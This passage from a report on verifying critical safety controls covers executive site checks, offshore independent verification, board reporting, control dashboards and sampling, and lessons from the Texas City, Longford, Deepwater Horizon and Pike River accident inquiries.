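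Human acts are harder to check than equipment, as mining risk specialist Jim Joy explains in a 2020 article on verification in *A Mining Guest Blog Series by Jim Joy*. He says there is little agreement between mining companies on how to verify controls. One company told him that about 80% of its critical controls for 20 unwanted events were human acts.

Joy suggests starting with observation. A supervisor might watch people climb onto equipment 100 times and see them keep three points of contact 78 times. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 85%. For such data to be trusted, Joy says, supervisors should see a large enough share of the occasions, perhaps 10% to 30%, and the act should happen regularly. The person should also be unaware of the observer, because people may be more careful when someone is watching.

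A company that watches workers secretly may lose their trust, which it needs if they are to report problems. Joy mentions satellite tracking as a way to observe vehicles in a surface mine. Workers can know about the tracking without changing their behaviour each time a supervisor appears. But neither secret observation nor tracking helps to check an act that people perform only in an emergency, such as shutting down a plant during a gas release. Drills probably give the best evidence there, though people usually know they are being tested.

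When observation is too weak, Joy recommends combining it with other evidence, such as reviews of training and procedures. His follow-up article (Wolters Kluwer, 2020) uses four yes-or-no statements to decide whether an act is acceptably effective. In some companies, supervisors observe the work and managers review the supporting systems, but nobody combines the two kinds of evidence to check whether good paperwork goes with poor practice.

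### The line-of-sight check

An executive can test the reporting chain with a line-of-sight check, which follows one control from the latest report down to the equipment or the person. The check can show whether that report was true and, if it was false, where the error came in, but it cannot show that all the company's controls work.

The executive should choose the control from the bowtie of a major hazard. A visitor who relies on what is easiest to see will notice handrails and hard hats, as executives did when they visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, hours before it exploded. The executive should not let the site choose, because a site manager will naturally offer the newest equipment. A control rated satisfactory in the last report is often the best choice, since the company already knows about the poorly rated ones.

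Unannounced visits show more of a site's ordinary state, because nobody has time to tidy up. But the key people may be away, a visitor to a dangerous plant needs an escort, and staff may feel that head office is trying to catch them out. A reasonable compromise is to announce the date but name the control on arrival. The site can then arrange safe access, and it cannot prepare that control specially or catch up on missed inspections. Surprise visits are still worth making sometimes, particularly at night or at weekends, when fewer managers are around.

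At the coal mine, the executive would bring the latest report and the page that sets out the requirement for the picks, watch an inspector compare some picks with the template, and read the original inspection sheets for the last few weeks. The executive would also check the list of overdue maintenance. Alvarez & Marsal's *Critical Control Management in Mining Is Only as Good as Its Execution* (2026) lists other signs of trouble, including a temporary barrier that nobody put back, a bypassed system and a workaround that has become normal. The firm sells help with this kind of work, but a visitor can look for these signs without a consultant.

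ICMM reports that bowties and one-page summaries of controls helped senior managers ask good questions about subjects outside their expertise. The executive does not need to know much about mining to ask:

- How would you know that this pick has to be replaced?
- When did an inspection last find a bad one, and what happened next?
- What do you do if the inspection is late and the shift is waiting to start?
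- Who can decide to keep cutting, and has anyone decided that this month?
- What would you want the board to know about this machine?

Asking an operator about a late inspection will probably reveal more than asking them to describe the procedure, which most people can recite. Operators should be able to answer without the mine manager beside them. If one gets into trouble after admitting to a shortcut, operators will tell the next executive only good news.

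The executive then compares the findings with the last report. If the report lists the picks as passed but the inspection sheets show worn ones, someone above the inspector changed or dropped the result. If the sheets match the report but not the picks, the inspection itself is unreliable. Even if all three match, the report may cover the wrong thing, for example by counting inspections and leaving out worn picks. The mine's documents can also be inconsistent. In ICMM's example, the control summary gives 30% quartz as the level to look for, but the description of the weekly review gives 5%. An executive could spot this quickly by reading the two pages side by side.

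One visit provides little evidence about the whole company. Suppose a tenth of the controls reported as satisfactory are not. An executive who checks two of them a year has a 19% chance of finding a false report. If six executives each check four, the chance rises to 92%. If all 24 checks match the reports, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 12% of its satisfactory reports are false. That still allows for a lot of broken controls, but few companies know even that much about their reports. These figures hold only if the executives choose the controls at random.

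### Independent verification offshore

Executives' visits are occasional and most executives are not engineers. The UK offshore industry has a more systematic check by outsiders. After the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, regulations in the 1990s introduced the idea of safety-critical elements, which are similar to critical controls, and required a process for examining their condition and performance. (Mining companies would call most of this assurance.)

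Under the present rules, the operator of an oil or gas installation lists its safety-critical elements and invites an independent and competent person to comment on the list. The operator must also draw up an examination scheme in consultation with such a person and record any reservations the person expresses. The scheme covers whether the equipment is suitable for its purpose and whether it remains in good condition. In practice the independent person is usually an engineer from an inspection company, who reads records, inspects equipment and watches some of the tests. The operator's staff do the rest.

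Independent checkers must not examine anything for which they are, or have been, responsible in a way that could compromise their judgement. They must also be sufficiently independent of the managers who run the installation. However, the operator normally pays them, so they may hesitate to press an unwelcome finding.

The offshore scheme comes closer than most to showing whether a control would work in the accident it is meant for. The written standard for each element usually covers its function, reliability and survivability, meaning whether it can keep working through the fire or explosion it was installed to deal with. An engineer can check part of its survivability without exposing it to fire, for example by examining the fire protection on a valve's cables.

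Findings are useful only if someone acts on them, so in the regular meetings that HSE recommends, senior managers might reasonably ask the checkers which of their findings has been open longest.

### What a board should ask for

The OECD's 2012 guide says that chief executives and boards should understand the company's main hazards and make sure they get data on whether the safeguards work. They should also visit sites, ask challenging questions and encourage people to bring them bad news. They should make sure that the company has enough competent people and that corrective work gets done.

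This advice is sensible but general. A chief executive who receives a folder full of safety statistics could believe that the company has followed it. A useful board paper also has to show which controls are not working and what people have decided to do about it. For the coal company, one page might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checks on critical controls this quarter | 400 due, 380 done, 9 found a failure |
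| Failed controls | Water sprays on shearer 2 gave too little pressure; shearer stopped for two days and repaired |
| Overdue tests | Pick inspections on shearers 6, 7 and 8, three weeks late because of work on the ventilation system |
| Decisions to run with a control impaired | Shearers 6, 7 and 8 kept cutting, with extra methane readings |
| Who accepted the risk | The mine manager, until the end of the month; nobody above the mine manager has reviewed it |
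| Disagreement | Internal audit recommended stopping shearer 7, where quartz is highest |

The top row needs the numbers of failed, completed and missed checks. Nine failures in 380 completed checks is a rate of 2.4%, but the rate would be 7.3% if all 20 missed checks had also failed. The board can't tell what the true rate is, and the report should make that clear.

The rows on impaired controls are probably the most important. Every large plant sometimes runs with a control out of order. This can be reasonable if someone has thought about it, added temporary protection and set an end date. It is much more dangerous when the equipment stays broken without anyone having decided to accept the risk. A named person who accepts the risk will have to explain the decision, and the board should ask why if the same name and the same valve appear for a third time.

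Directors cannot read about every late inspection, so the company has to set a threshold for reporting a problem to them in full. It might always report the failure of a control against explosions in full, but include a slightly late check on a well-protected tank only in the totals. The board should approve the threshold, because it determines which problems directors do not see in detail.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

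A report to the board of the coal company passes through a supervisor, a line manager, a mine manager, a chief operating officer and a chief executive. Suppose that each of the five passes on a given piece of bad news with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that it reaches the board is

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

If five people in a reporting chain are fairly honest and each passes on 80% of the bad news, only about a third of it reaches the board. For 90% to reach the board, each person would have to pass on about 98%. The 80% is an assumption, and nobody has measured a general figure.

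Because of these losses, hearing of no faults should reassure a director only a little. Suppose that a mine has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and that the board would hear of a fault only a third of the time. If the board hears nothing, the chance of a fault is still about 14%.

The model is too simple in at least two ways. Managers have to summarise, and a line manager who leaves out a loose bolt has done nothing wrong. The losses are also unlikely to be independent. Perhaps 80% of bad news is ordinary and everyone passes it on, while the other 20% would embarrass the mine manager and always stops at the mine. The board would then receive 80% of the bad news instead of a third, but never the part that a manager had reason to hide. Asking everyone to be a bit more open would do little to get that part to the board.

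Companies can make the chain less dependent on individual judgement by deciding in advance which findings must be reported up, how fast and to whom. For example, the maintenance system could message the chief operating officer and the chair of the audit committee whenever a critical inspection is seven days late, and nobody in between could hold the message back. In the simple model, reporting would then depend only on the supervisor's record, and 80% of the late inspections would reach the top.

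People can get around these triggers by postponing the due date, recording an inspection they did not do, or arguing that the control was never critical. They also learn to ignore a trigger that fires every day. The company therefore has to record any change to a due date or to a control's critical status, and check how often each trigger leads to a decision.

A second reporting line gives the news another route to the board. At East Coast Coal, internal audit works for the audit and risk committee, separately from the managers who run the mine. If an auditor inspects the picks and reports to the committee through a head of audit, the news passes through two people. If each again has a 0.8 chance of passing it on, it has a 64% chance of getting through the audit line and about a 76% chance of getting through at least one line. If the auditor only reads the supervisor's records, anything the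 supervisor leaves out reaches neither line, and the combined figure falls to about 63%. Auditors therefore have a good reason to go underground, though they will visit far less often than the supervisor and may miss a problem that lasts only a few weeks.

Executives and directors can also open a few of the original inspection sheets at random and compare them with the summary. Each sheet needs a date, a measurement and the name of the person who did the check, because a tick in a box shows almost nothing about the condition of what was checked. This works best when executives and directors ask about a surprising result before they blame anyone for it, because otherwise supervisors will start writing what they think will satisfy the board.

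## What a control dashboard can and cannot show

A dashboard displays the status of many controls as a few figures or colours. If it reads the maintenance records directly, no manager in between can leave out a late inspection, and executives can check it any day instead of waiting for a quarterly meeting. But people still enter the records, choose which equipment to include and write the rules that turn records into colours, and a mistake in a rule affects every screen at once.

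### Where the colours come from

| Record | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance system | Which inspections and repairs people have recorded, postponed or left overdue | Work that people recorded badly or not at all |
| Test results | The control worked on that date | Anything that has gone wrong since |
| Register of overrides | Someone has deliberately switched a control off | Overrides that nobody registered |
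| Live signals | The instrument has power and is sending a reading | Whether the reading is right |
| Training and drill records | People attended, or responded in an exercise | What they would do in a real emergency |
| Field checks | A person saw the control in use | Controls that nobody chose to visit |

The software then applies rules, and Joseph's paper on Atlantic LNG, the gas company in Trinidad and Tobago, gives an unusually full set. The company sorts its safety equipment into eight groups, such as ignition control and shutdown systems, and gives each item one of three ratings. "Effective" means the item works and has no known defects. "Partially effective" means it has defects that may soon affect it, or is overdue for inspection but has backup. "Impaired" means it does not meet its performance requirement. A temporary repair generally becomes impaired if it stays in place past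 its approved date and nobody can confirm that it is sound.

The colour a dashboard gives a control can depend on which records it uses. *Using Data to Build a Picture of Safety* (Ward and Mostert), an account by a software vendor and an oil company, describes a level alarm on a vessel that separates oil from gas. The alarm's live signal was green, but the maintenance system showed that its quarterly calibration was overdue, so the combined display rated that check amber. A dashboard with only the live signal would have shown a healthy alarm, although an alarm can send a steady signal while reading half a metre too high.

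### Two schemes for choosing indicators

Companies can use HSG254, a 2006 HSE guide still on the regulator's website, to help decide which of these records to turn into indicators. It pairs leading with lagging indicators for "risk control systems", such as inspection and maintenance, staff competence and plant changes. Several of these are what this report calls supporting measures.

Managers first agree what each risk control system should achieve. They then choose one lagging indicator that shows when it has not been achieved, and one or two leading indicators for the system's most important parts. In HSE's example, a chemical storage site with 160 tanks has ten risk control systems, and so at most 30 indicators. For inspection and maintenance, the lagging indicator is the number of unexpected leaks from hoses, pumps, tanks and similar equipment. The leading indicators are the percentage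 of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected or tested, and the percentage of repairs finished on time.

The percentage of inspections done on schedule is the more common indicator, but a site can complete every inspection on time and still find a third of its equipment broken. HSE considered this indicator and rejected it because test performance is closer to the outcome managers want.

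If the leading indicators are good and the lagging one is bad, HSE thinks people are probably doing the wrong things well. In the opposite case, it thinks the leading indicators are probably too far removed from the control that matters. Managers should be cautious about this second reading because, as with the rusted relief valve at the gas plant, the lagging indicator can stay good for years after a control has failed. Before dropping the leading indicator, a manager should estimate how many failures the lagging one would have shown by now if the controls had deteriorated. If the estimate is less than one, the good result is very weak evidence that the controls are working.

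The second scheme came out of an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents in the US, found that BP and the rest of the industry typically judged process safety by trends in personal injuries. The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to write a standard jointly with the steelworkers' union (*Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2022). The result was API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition (2021), which sorts indicators into four tiers. The examples below come from *Driving PSM Performance Beyond KPI Metrics* (Behie, 2018), slides by a risk manager at the oil company Occidental.

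| Tier | What it counts | Examples | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | An uncontrolled release that meets any of API's most serious criteria | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | An uncontrolled release that meets only the milder criteria | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens; a safety device fails in a test; the plant exceeds its safe operating limits | Inside the site |
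| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Repairs finished on time; emergency drills held; procedures reviewed | Inside the site |

Keim explained in slides for API that API defines Tiers 1 and 2, while each company defines its own Tiers 3 and 4. A director can therefore compare the company's large leaks with a competitor's, but large leaks are rare. Failed tests are more common and better indicate the current condition of the controls, but the director can't compare the company's figure with any other company's.

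The board should also know who wrote the definitions. According to Keim's slides, the three unions on the drafting committee withdrew in August 2009, before API published the first edition. In 2022 the CSB judged the standard an "acceptable alternative" and noted that the committee had no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups.

HSE and API use "leading" differently. A shutdown valve that fails a routine test lowers a leading indicator under HSE's scheme, while API's scheme counts the failure in Tier 3, between the most lagging and most leading tiers. Knowing what event a company is counting is more useful than knowing the indicator's label. In *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023), the National Academies expect trends in process safety incidents to be better indicators of high-risk events, but whether those trends track major accidents is a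 separate question.

### Valaris's live system

Both schemes produce periodic figures, whereas Valaris, an offshore drilling contractor, built a display that updates continuously. Reinert (2026), who works for Valaris, describes the display, BarrierPulse, in *Real-time dashboard integrates data across systems to quantify, visualize barrier degradation*. He started from the problem that controls could be "green" because they were supposed to be under the company's model, while small signs in separate systems suggested otherwise.

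BarrierPulse combines records of maintenance and inspections, training and competence, and field checks and drills. It holds more than a million data points from the whole fleet and links them to defined major accident events, the company's term for its worst scenarios. For each event, users see a coloured summary and the people, equipment and processes behind it. They can move from the fleet to one rig, and from there to the overdue inspection or missed check that caused a poor rating.

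The scoring uses a Barrier Erosion Index, which weights each element of a control by its importance and rises more when a heavily weighted element deteriorates. When the index passes set thresholds, the system notifies rig managers, then staff onshore, then senior managers and executives if necessary. Users can record a repair or a temporary precaution for an element and see whether its condition improves. Reinert says this reveals recurring faults.

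The most useful feature for an executive is probably the automatic notification, because it does not depend on the reporting chain. It works only as well as its weights and thresholds, which Reinert does not publish. His description suggests that the index adds up weighted faults. If so, and if a failed blowout preventer (the valves that seal a well in an emergency) scored 10 and a late drill scored 1, ten late drills would look as bad as a failed preventer. A sum also gives two failed controls the same score whether they protect against different causes or the same one, although it is much more dangerous when they protect against the same one.

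Reinert claims that BarrierPulse lets teams see deterioration early, understand it and act before the risk becomes unacceptable. He gives no figures for faults caught early, faults missed or accidents avoided, and reports no outside check. He also says that the system is unfinished and that predicting deterioration is still a longer-term aim.

The regulators' records are inconclusive. Baker reported in *Valaris receives tenth UK safety warning in five years* (June 2026) that a Valaris subsidiary had received ten improvement notices from HSE. Eight of them concerned lifting, deck gratings and asbestos, so they are of little use for judging a system designed for blowouts and similar events. A more relevant notice is NOPSEMA's *OHS Improvement Notice 2004* (the number is not a year), in which the Australian offshore regulator objected to how the company had used its procedure for approving changes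 on the rig Valaris MS-1. It found that the procedure's use was ambiguous and subjective, and that it had served to justify continuing well operations with a blowout preventer that did not meet the company's standard. If a dashboard shows a control with an approved deviation as acceptable, its colour can change without any change to the equipment.

In a set of slides titled *Riggvedlikehold* ("Rig maintenance"), Jørgenvåg, a Transocean employee, named data quality as the challenge for control dashboards and said that more elaborate software was not necessarily the solution. He pointed out that the controls are on the rig, where people can check them at any time.

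Most published accounts of live systems come, like Reinert's, from the companies that run or sell them. These companies know the systems best, and Joseph is frank about what went wrong at Atlantic LNG, but they have little reason to publish a failure. None of the accounts by Reinert, Joseph, Behie, or Ward and Mostert compares the dashboard colours with independent tests. To make that comparison, someone from outside would pick green controls at random, test them and publish how many fail.

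### Twenty failures among a thousand controls

Even if every colour is correct, a total can mislead. Suppose a company has 1,000 controls and its dashboard shows 98% of them green. To see what the other 20 mean, assume the company has 50 unwanted events, each with five possible causes, and four controls between each cause and the event. (This ignores the controls that limit consequences.) Each cause arises once in ten years, and a green control still fails one time in ten when it is needed, independently of the others.

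When every control is green, a given cause gets past all four once in 100,000 years (0.1 × 0.1^4 a year). There are 250 such lines, so the company should expect an unwanted event about once in 400 years.

| Where the 20 failures are | Share of controls green | Expected unwanted events |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 100% | One in 400 years |
| On 20 different lines | 98% | One in about 230 years |
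| All on one bowtie | 98% | One in about two years |

For the same percentage of failed controls, the risk depends on where the failures are. If 20 failed controls are scattered across 20 lines, each line has three controls left instead of four, and the total risk less than doubles. If all 20 are on one bowtie, five causes have no working controls, and the risk is more than a hundred times greater than when the failures are scattered.

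The second case is realistic because real failures share causes, such as a maintenance crew using the wrong method or a budget cut that postpones every test on one tank. If failures occurred at random, the chance that even one line would lose all four controls would be only about one in 34,000. A company should therefore look for clusters of failures.

Grouping controls by accident scenario shows 49 events with every control working and one with none. Grouping them by equipment type would hide this if the 20 failures on one bowtie were spread across valves, alarms and gas detectors, because each type would still be mostly green. *Dynamic Management of Safeguards* (2024), a conference abstract, describes dashboards moving from maintenance data by category to the status of particular scenarios. It also describes a future stage that would use each control's probability of failure on demand to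 update the estimated risk.

HSE's guide avoids the problem with averages in a different way. A company-wide indicator turns red if the same indicator is red at any site. It cannot hide a cluster of failures, but it can be red nearly all the time. If it covers 100 controls, each with a 2% chance of being out of order, and one failure turns it red, it will be red 87% of the time, and executives will soon stop looking at it. HSE also allows companies to give more weight to the most important systems at each site, which reduces the problem but again raises the question of who sets the weights.

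Joseph suggests that a company might shut equipment down unless at least two groups of controls remain effective against each cause, with the same minimum on the other side of the bowtie. Under this rule, the company in the example could keep running with the scattered failures but would have to stop with the cluster. The remaining groups must also be independent of each other. Ward and Mostert add that a temporary precaution often relies on another control. When a hydrogen sulphide detector is out of service, for example, the plant depends more on its general gas detectors. If those are also faulty, the precaution is ineffective, so the dashboard should show both types of detector together.

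### How many controls to check

The colours themselves need checking, and nobody can test every control at once. Suppose that 5% of a company's controls have failed without anyone noticing. If someone checks *n* controls at random, the chance of missing every failure is 0.95^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one,

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* = 59

Checkers also miss failures. If a checker recognises only half of them, each check has a 2.5% chance of finding one, and the company needs 119 checks for the same confidence. With only 59, it has about a 78% chance of finding at least one failure.

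Like the figures for executives' visits, these numbers hold only for random checks. Suppose half of the controls are easy to reach, and 1% of those have failed. The other half are behind locked doors or need a shutdown to test, and 9% of those have failed. The overall rate is still 5%, but a checker who does 59 checks on the easy half has only a 45% chance of finding a failure. Announcing a visit has the same effect if the site repairs four out of five faults beforehand. Head office can avoid both problems by using a random number generator to pick controls from a complete list, and by accepting that some of the checks will be inconvenient.

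Random checks across the whole company are also poor at finding clusters. If all 20 failures are on one bowtie, 59 random checks have about a 70% chance of finding at least one and about a one in three chance of finding two or more. A single failed valve would probably look like an isolated fault. Checking one randomly chosen control from each of the 50 bowties takes fewer checks and is certain to reach the affected bowtie, although the checker still has to recognise the fault. The company would need to check one control on each of the 250 lines to be sure of finding a smaller cluster, such as four failed controls on one line.

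### Controls that nobody has tested

Under Atlantic LNG's definition, a control is effective if it works and has no known defects. An untested control has no known defects, so the software can easily treat it as green. Joseph found that the company had no inspection or maintenance strategy for assuring the safety function of equipment that staff had not labelled as safety-critical. Such equipment has no due date for inspection or maintenance, so it can't become overdue.

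The longer a control goes untested, the weaker a green dashboard status is as evidence that it works. If a control develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, the chance that it has failed after ten years without a test is about 63% (1 − e^−1). Its record for those years contains no failures and no late inspections, so it looks better than the record of a similar control that technicians have tested every year and sometimes repaired.

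### What targets do to the records

Indicators also become less reliable when people gain from good results. Suppose a site has 100 safety inspections due each year and must complete 95% of them on time. Ninety are quick, and ten require a shutdown that interrupts production. The manager can meet the target by doing all the quick ones and five of the others. If the same five are skipped every year, the dashboard will show 95% for four years while five controls go uninspected. A limit on how late any single inspection can be would prevent this.

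HSE recommends that the management team, rather than the person responsible for an activity, decide how far an indicator may slip before senior managers hear about it. This stops a maintenance supervisor from choosing a lenient limit, but it is less effective if the managers' own bonuses depend on the indicator's colour on the dashboard.

When a bonus is at stake, a technician might free a sticking valve just before the official test and record a pass, or a supervisor might close a repair order early. Neither would have to lie outright. If the company pays for low fault counts, the most diligent crew will earn the smallest bonus because it will find the most faults. This is an argument from incentives, and the accounts of live dashboards do not measure the size of the effect.

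Atlantic LNG's results show that progress towards a target can be hard to interpret. The company's goal was to have no ineffective controls without an approval or a temporary precaution in place. This is reasonable, but a site can reach it by signing approvals as well as by making repairs. Joseph reports that the number of ineffective controls fell by 90%, but also that duplicate repair orders and orders more than five years old had distorted the results. Deleting those orders would make the records more accurate and lower the count without repairing anything. Joseph does not separate repairs from data corrections, so the 90% fall does not show how much safer the plant became.

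A company that wants to use pay as an incentive could reward people for reporting and repairing faults, and have outsiders recheck a random sample of the records. The share of rechecks that contradict the original record would be a good figure for the dashboard, as long as nobody's bonus depends on keeping it low.

### Designing the display

The simplest improvement is to add a third status, "unknown". A control should show as working only if someone has recent evidence that it works, as failed if someone has found a fault, and otherwise as unknown. When a test becomes overdue, the status should change to unknown automatically. Atlantic LNG's "partially effective" status is a guess about equipment that nobody inspected on time. A company that reports 98% green might find recent evidence of working for only 70% of its controls, with 2% failed and 28% unknown.

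The display should also give the date and type of the evidence, because a visual check last week and a full test last year support different conclusions. For the petrol tank described earlier, part of the screen might look like this (the entries are illustrative):

| Control | Status | Latest evidence | Age of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine level control | Working | Technician compared the gauge with a hand measurement | 3 days |
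| Alarm and operator response | Unknown | Alarm sounded in a test; nobody timed the operator | 5 months |
| Automatic trip | Unknown | Full test passed; next test overdue | 54 weeks |
| Bund | Failed | Inspector found cracked sealant | 1 day |

This dashboard shows good evidence for only one of the four controls. If it turned red only for known faults, three of them would be green. The trip is overdue for its test, so the terminal's own trigger requires it to stop deliveries into the tank.

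Finally, the user should be able to open the record behind each entry. BarrierPulse lets users trace a poor rating to its cause, such as an overdue inspection. Opening a good rating is just as important, because wrongly showing a control as working is the more dangerous mistake. An executive who clicks on the trip's last pass should see the original test sheet, including the level at which the switch responded and how many seconds the valve took to close.

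## Accident inquiries: what senior managers knew beforehand

After a major accident, investigators examine the failed controls, read years of audits and emails, and question people from the control room to the boardroom. They can then compare the condition of the controls with what senior managers believed about it. Published accounts of dashboards do not make this comparison. Inquiries into accidents at a refinery, a gas plant, a drilling rig and two coal mines found that what senior managers believed differed greatly from the actual condition of the controls.

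### Texas City refinery, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were starting up a unit that raises the octane of petrol. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), they left a drain valve closed for more than three hours while liquid flowed into a distillation tower. The liquid, normally six and a half feet deep, reached 158 feet and overflowed into a drum whose stack opened to the air. Nearly a full tanker truck of flammable liquid escaped from the stack in under two minutes, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers that stood too close to the unit.

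Several controls had failed:

- The level instrument showed less than nine feet and falling while the tower was filling up. Its calibration came from data sheets that nobody had probably updated since 1975.
- One high-level alarm sounded early in the morning, but a second did not work.
- The alarm on the drum did not sound either. The refinery had no written method for testing it, and the method that staff used went against the manufacturer's advice.
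- The drum vented to the open air, where a flare would have burned the vapour safely. Cost had discouraged refinery officials from installing one.

Some of these faults did not show in the refinery's records. Supervisors knew that the level instrument had problems but signed off equipment checks that had not been done. The maintenance software also let staff close a repair order when nobody had made the repair. A dashboard based on those records would have shown the instrument as checked.

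The CSB counted eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same drum, and the refinery had investigated three of them. A federal rule required a study of whether the tower's relief system could cope with an emergency, and by 2005 that study was 13 years overdue.

In August 2005, the CSB urged BP to set up an independent panel on safety at its five US refineries. BP formed and paid for the panel, which former US Secretary of State James Baker chaired. Its 11 members included Nancy Leveson, the critic of bowties, and Frank Bowman, who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Bowman (2007) summarised the panel's findings for Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman*.

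The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, and that this gave the company false confidence. BP did track some figures related to process safety, but apparently "did not understand or accept" what they indicated about the risk of a major accident.

The panel also found BP's audits weak. They mainly checked that the management systems required by law were in place, and BP does not seem to have used the audits to find out whether those systems made the refineries safe. Auditors kept finding the same faults, especially overdue inspections and tests of equipment, which shows that earlier findings had not led to lasting fixes.

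In its formal reports, BP combined the refineries' figures as they went up the company, so senior managers no longer saw separate figures for each refinery. But according to the CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, BP shared a series of audits and special studies with executives in London and gave them to at least one member of the executive board. The CSB's investigators found serious warnings in every year from 2002.

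| Year | Warnings inside BP |
|---|---|
| 2002 | The new refinery manager found the infrastructure and equipment "in complete decline". A follow-up study raised serious concerns about a major accident, and another report blamed a decade of reduced maintenance spending |
| 2003 | An external audit found inadequate training, many overdue action items and infrastructure in poor condition |
| 2004 | Accidents killed three people. Auditors from London found widespread tolerance of rule-breaking across 35 business units. A staff survey found exceptional fear of a catastrophe |
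| 2005 | The safety plan listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" |

Managers and executives responded by trying to improve safety, but they focused mostly on slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Maintenance spending rose in 2004, largely to meet environmental rules and to deal with accidents and breakdowns that had already happened. That same year, executives challenged the refineries to cut their budgets by 25%, after a 25% cut in fixed costs in 1999. By the day of the explosion, one control board operator was running three process units. A 2003 BP hazard review had recommended a second operator during startups, but the refinery never provided one.

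Merritt blamed the refinery's decline on cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest, whereas the panel did not have enough information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety. Both could be right, because executives can cut a budget without asking how the cut will affect the controls. The CSB's lead investigator, Don Holmstrom, said BP's executives did this.

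Few people near the top of BP had the job or the background to connect overdue inspections with the risk of an explosion. BP's refining business had no senior leader dedicated to process safety, and the CSB asked BP to appoint an additional director with process safety expertise. Such a director might have understood the danger of the backlog, but could not have told from the combined figures which refinery had the backlog. The panel wrote that there appeared to be a "substantial gulf" between the actual performance of BP's process safety systems and the company's perception of that performance.

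*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) included a survey of the refineries' workforce on six subjects: reporting of process safety problems, management's commitment, supervisors' support, procedures and equipment, workers' power to act on their concerns, and training. Such a survey can show whether technicians who know that a relief valve is broken expect anyone to listen, but it cannot test the valves themselves.

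Because the panel also used interviews, site visits and technical reviews, it could distinguish between the refineries. Cherry Point had a very open and trusting atmosphere and Carson a generally good one, but BP had not established trust between managers and workers at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting.

### Longford gas plant, 1998

BP's auditors at least reported bad news, whereas those at Longford, a gas plant that Esso ran in Victoria, Australia, gave a good report.

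On 25 September 1998, a pump failure at Esso's Longford gas plant stopped the flow of warm oil through a heat exchanger. The metal cooled far below its normal temperature and became brittle. When operators restarted the warm oil, the vessel cracked and released a cloud of vapour that caught fire. Two workers died, eight were injured, and much of Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks. The operators did not know that warming the cold vessel was dangerous. Esso had planned a systematic hazard study of that part of the plant but never did it.

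Hopkins gave expert evidence to the royal commission on the accident and later wrote *Lessons from Longford* (2000). He pointed to an audit that Esso's parent company, Exxon, did about six months before the explosion. The auditors told senior managers that staff understood the safety management system and used it widely, but did not tell them about the missing hazard study. Hopkins thought audits like this reassure top managers without telling them much about their hazards. An executive who receives a clean audit could ask for a list of the studies and tests that the site has not yet done.

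### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Executives who distrust audits can visit sites themselves. On 20 April 2010, two executives from BP and two from Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned in the Gulf of Mexico. *Management Walk-Arounds* (Hopkins, 2011) reports that they landed by helicopter about seven hours before the blowout, for what the companies called a "management visibility tour". They were still on board when the well blew out, killing 11 people.

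The cement at the bottom of the well had not sealed off the oil and gas, and the crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed this. Another control was to compare the fluid flowing into the well with the fluid flowing out, since more coming out than going in is a warning that oil or gas is entering. Hopkins (2011), in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout*, a working paper for the CSB, argues that neither Transocean nor BP was serious about making this early warning work. The last control, the blowout preventer on the sea floor, failed to seal the well.

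During the tour, the visitors asked about slips, trips and falls. They had also come to give the crew a safety award, according to *Out of sight out of mind*, a UNC Kenan-Flagler article about a member of one of the inquiry committees.

Hopkins points out that all four managers had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers, so lack of knowledge does not explain what they missed. He thinks they would almost certainly have seen the need to intervene if they had paid attention to the well. In *Management walk-arounds*, he says that some companies require senior managers to make a certain number of visits each year, and that visitors too often understand safety as preventing minor injuries.

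According to Hopkins, the visitors also held back out of politeness. Their tour reached the drillers' cabin while the crew was discussing the puzzling test results, and they moved on to avoid getting in the way. This was reasonable, since a distracted crew can make mistakes and a manager who takes over undermines the people in charge. But the visitors could have come back an hour later and asked how the crew had decided that the well had passed its test. This line-of-sight check on a critical control would have taken a few minutes.

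### Pike River mine, 2010

The directors of Pike River Coal had even less contact with their controls. On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the company's new mine in New Zealand and 29 men died. In its *Commission's Report*, the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy found that the mine was producing coal before its infrastructure was complete, and that its inadequate systems included ventilation and methane drainage.

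Methane is explosive when it makes up 5% to 15% of the air. At Pike River, readings above 5% were frequent and people had bypassed safety devices. Barrett reports in *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures* that the former chairman, John Dow, told the commission he had not known about either. He had expected managers to report such problems at the monthly meetings, and he accepted that the system had failed.

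Four days before the Pike River explosion, the mine manager told the board that gas was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem, according to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*. Nobody had told the directors about a July 2010 insurance survey of the mine. The board assumed it would hear of any major concern and did not verify that the mine had effective systems for managing risk.

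Caruana's *Pike report passes damning indictment on management neglect* reports that the commission concluded the directors had not ensured that anyone was managing health and safety properly. The commission thought mining should have stopped until the company could manage the risks.

A director with little knowledge of engineering could have seen that something was badly wrong by asking for the month's highest methane readings, as long as they knew that methane can explode at a concentration of 5%.

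### Grosvenor mine, 2020

Pike River was a small company with a half-finished mine. Anglo American, which owned the Grosvenor coal mine in Queensland, was one of the world's largest mining companies and a member of ICMM. Its incident reports already had a place for investigators to record the failure of a critical control.

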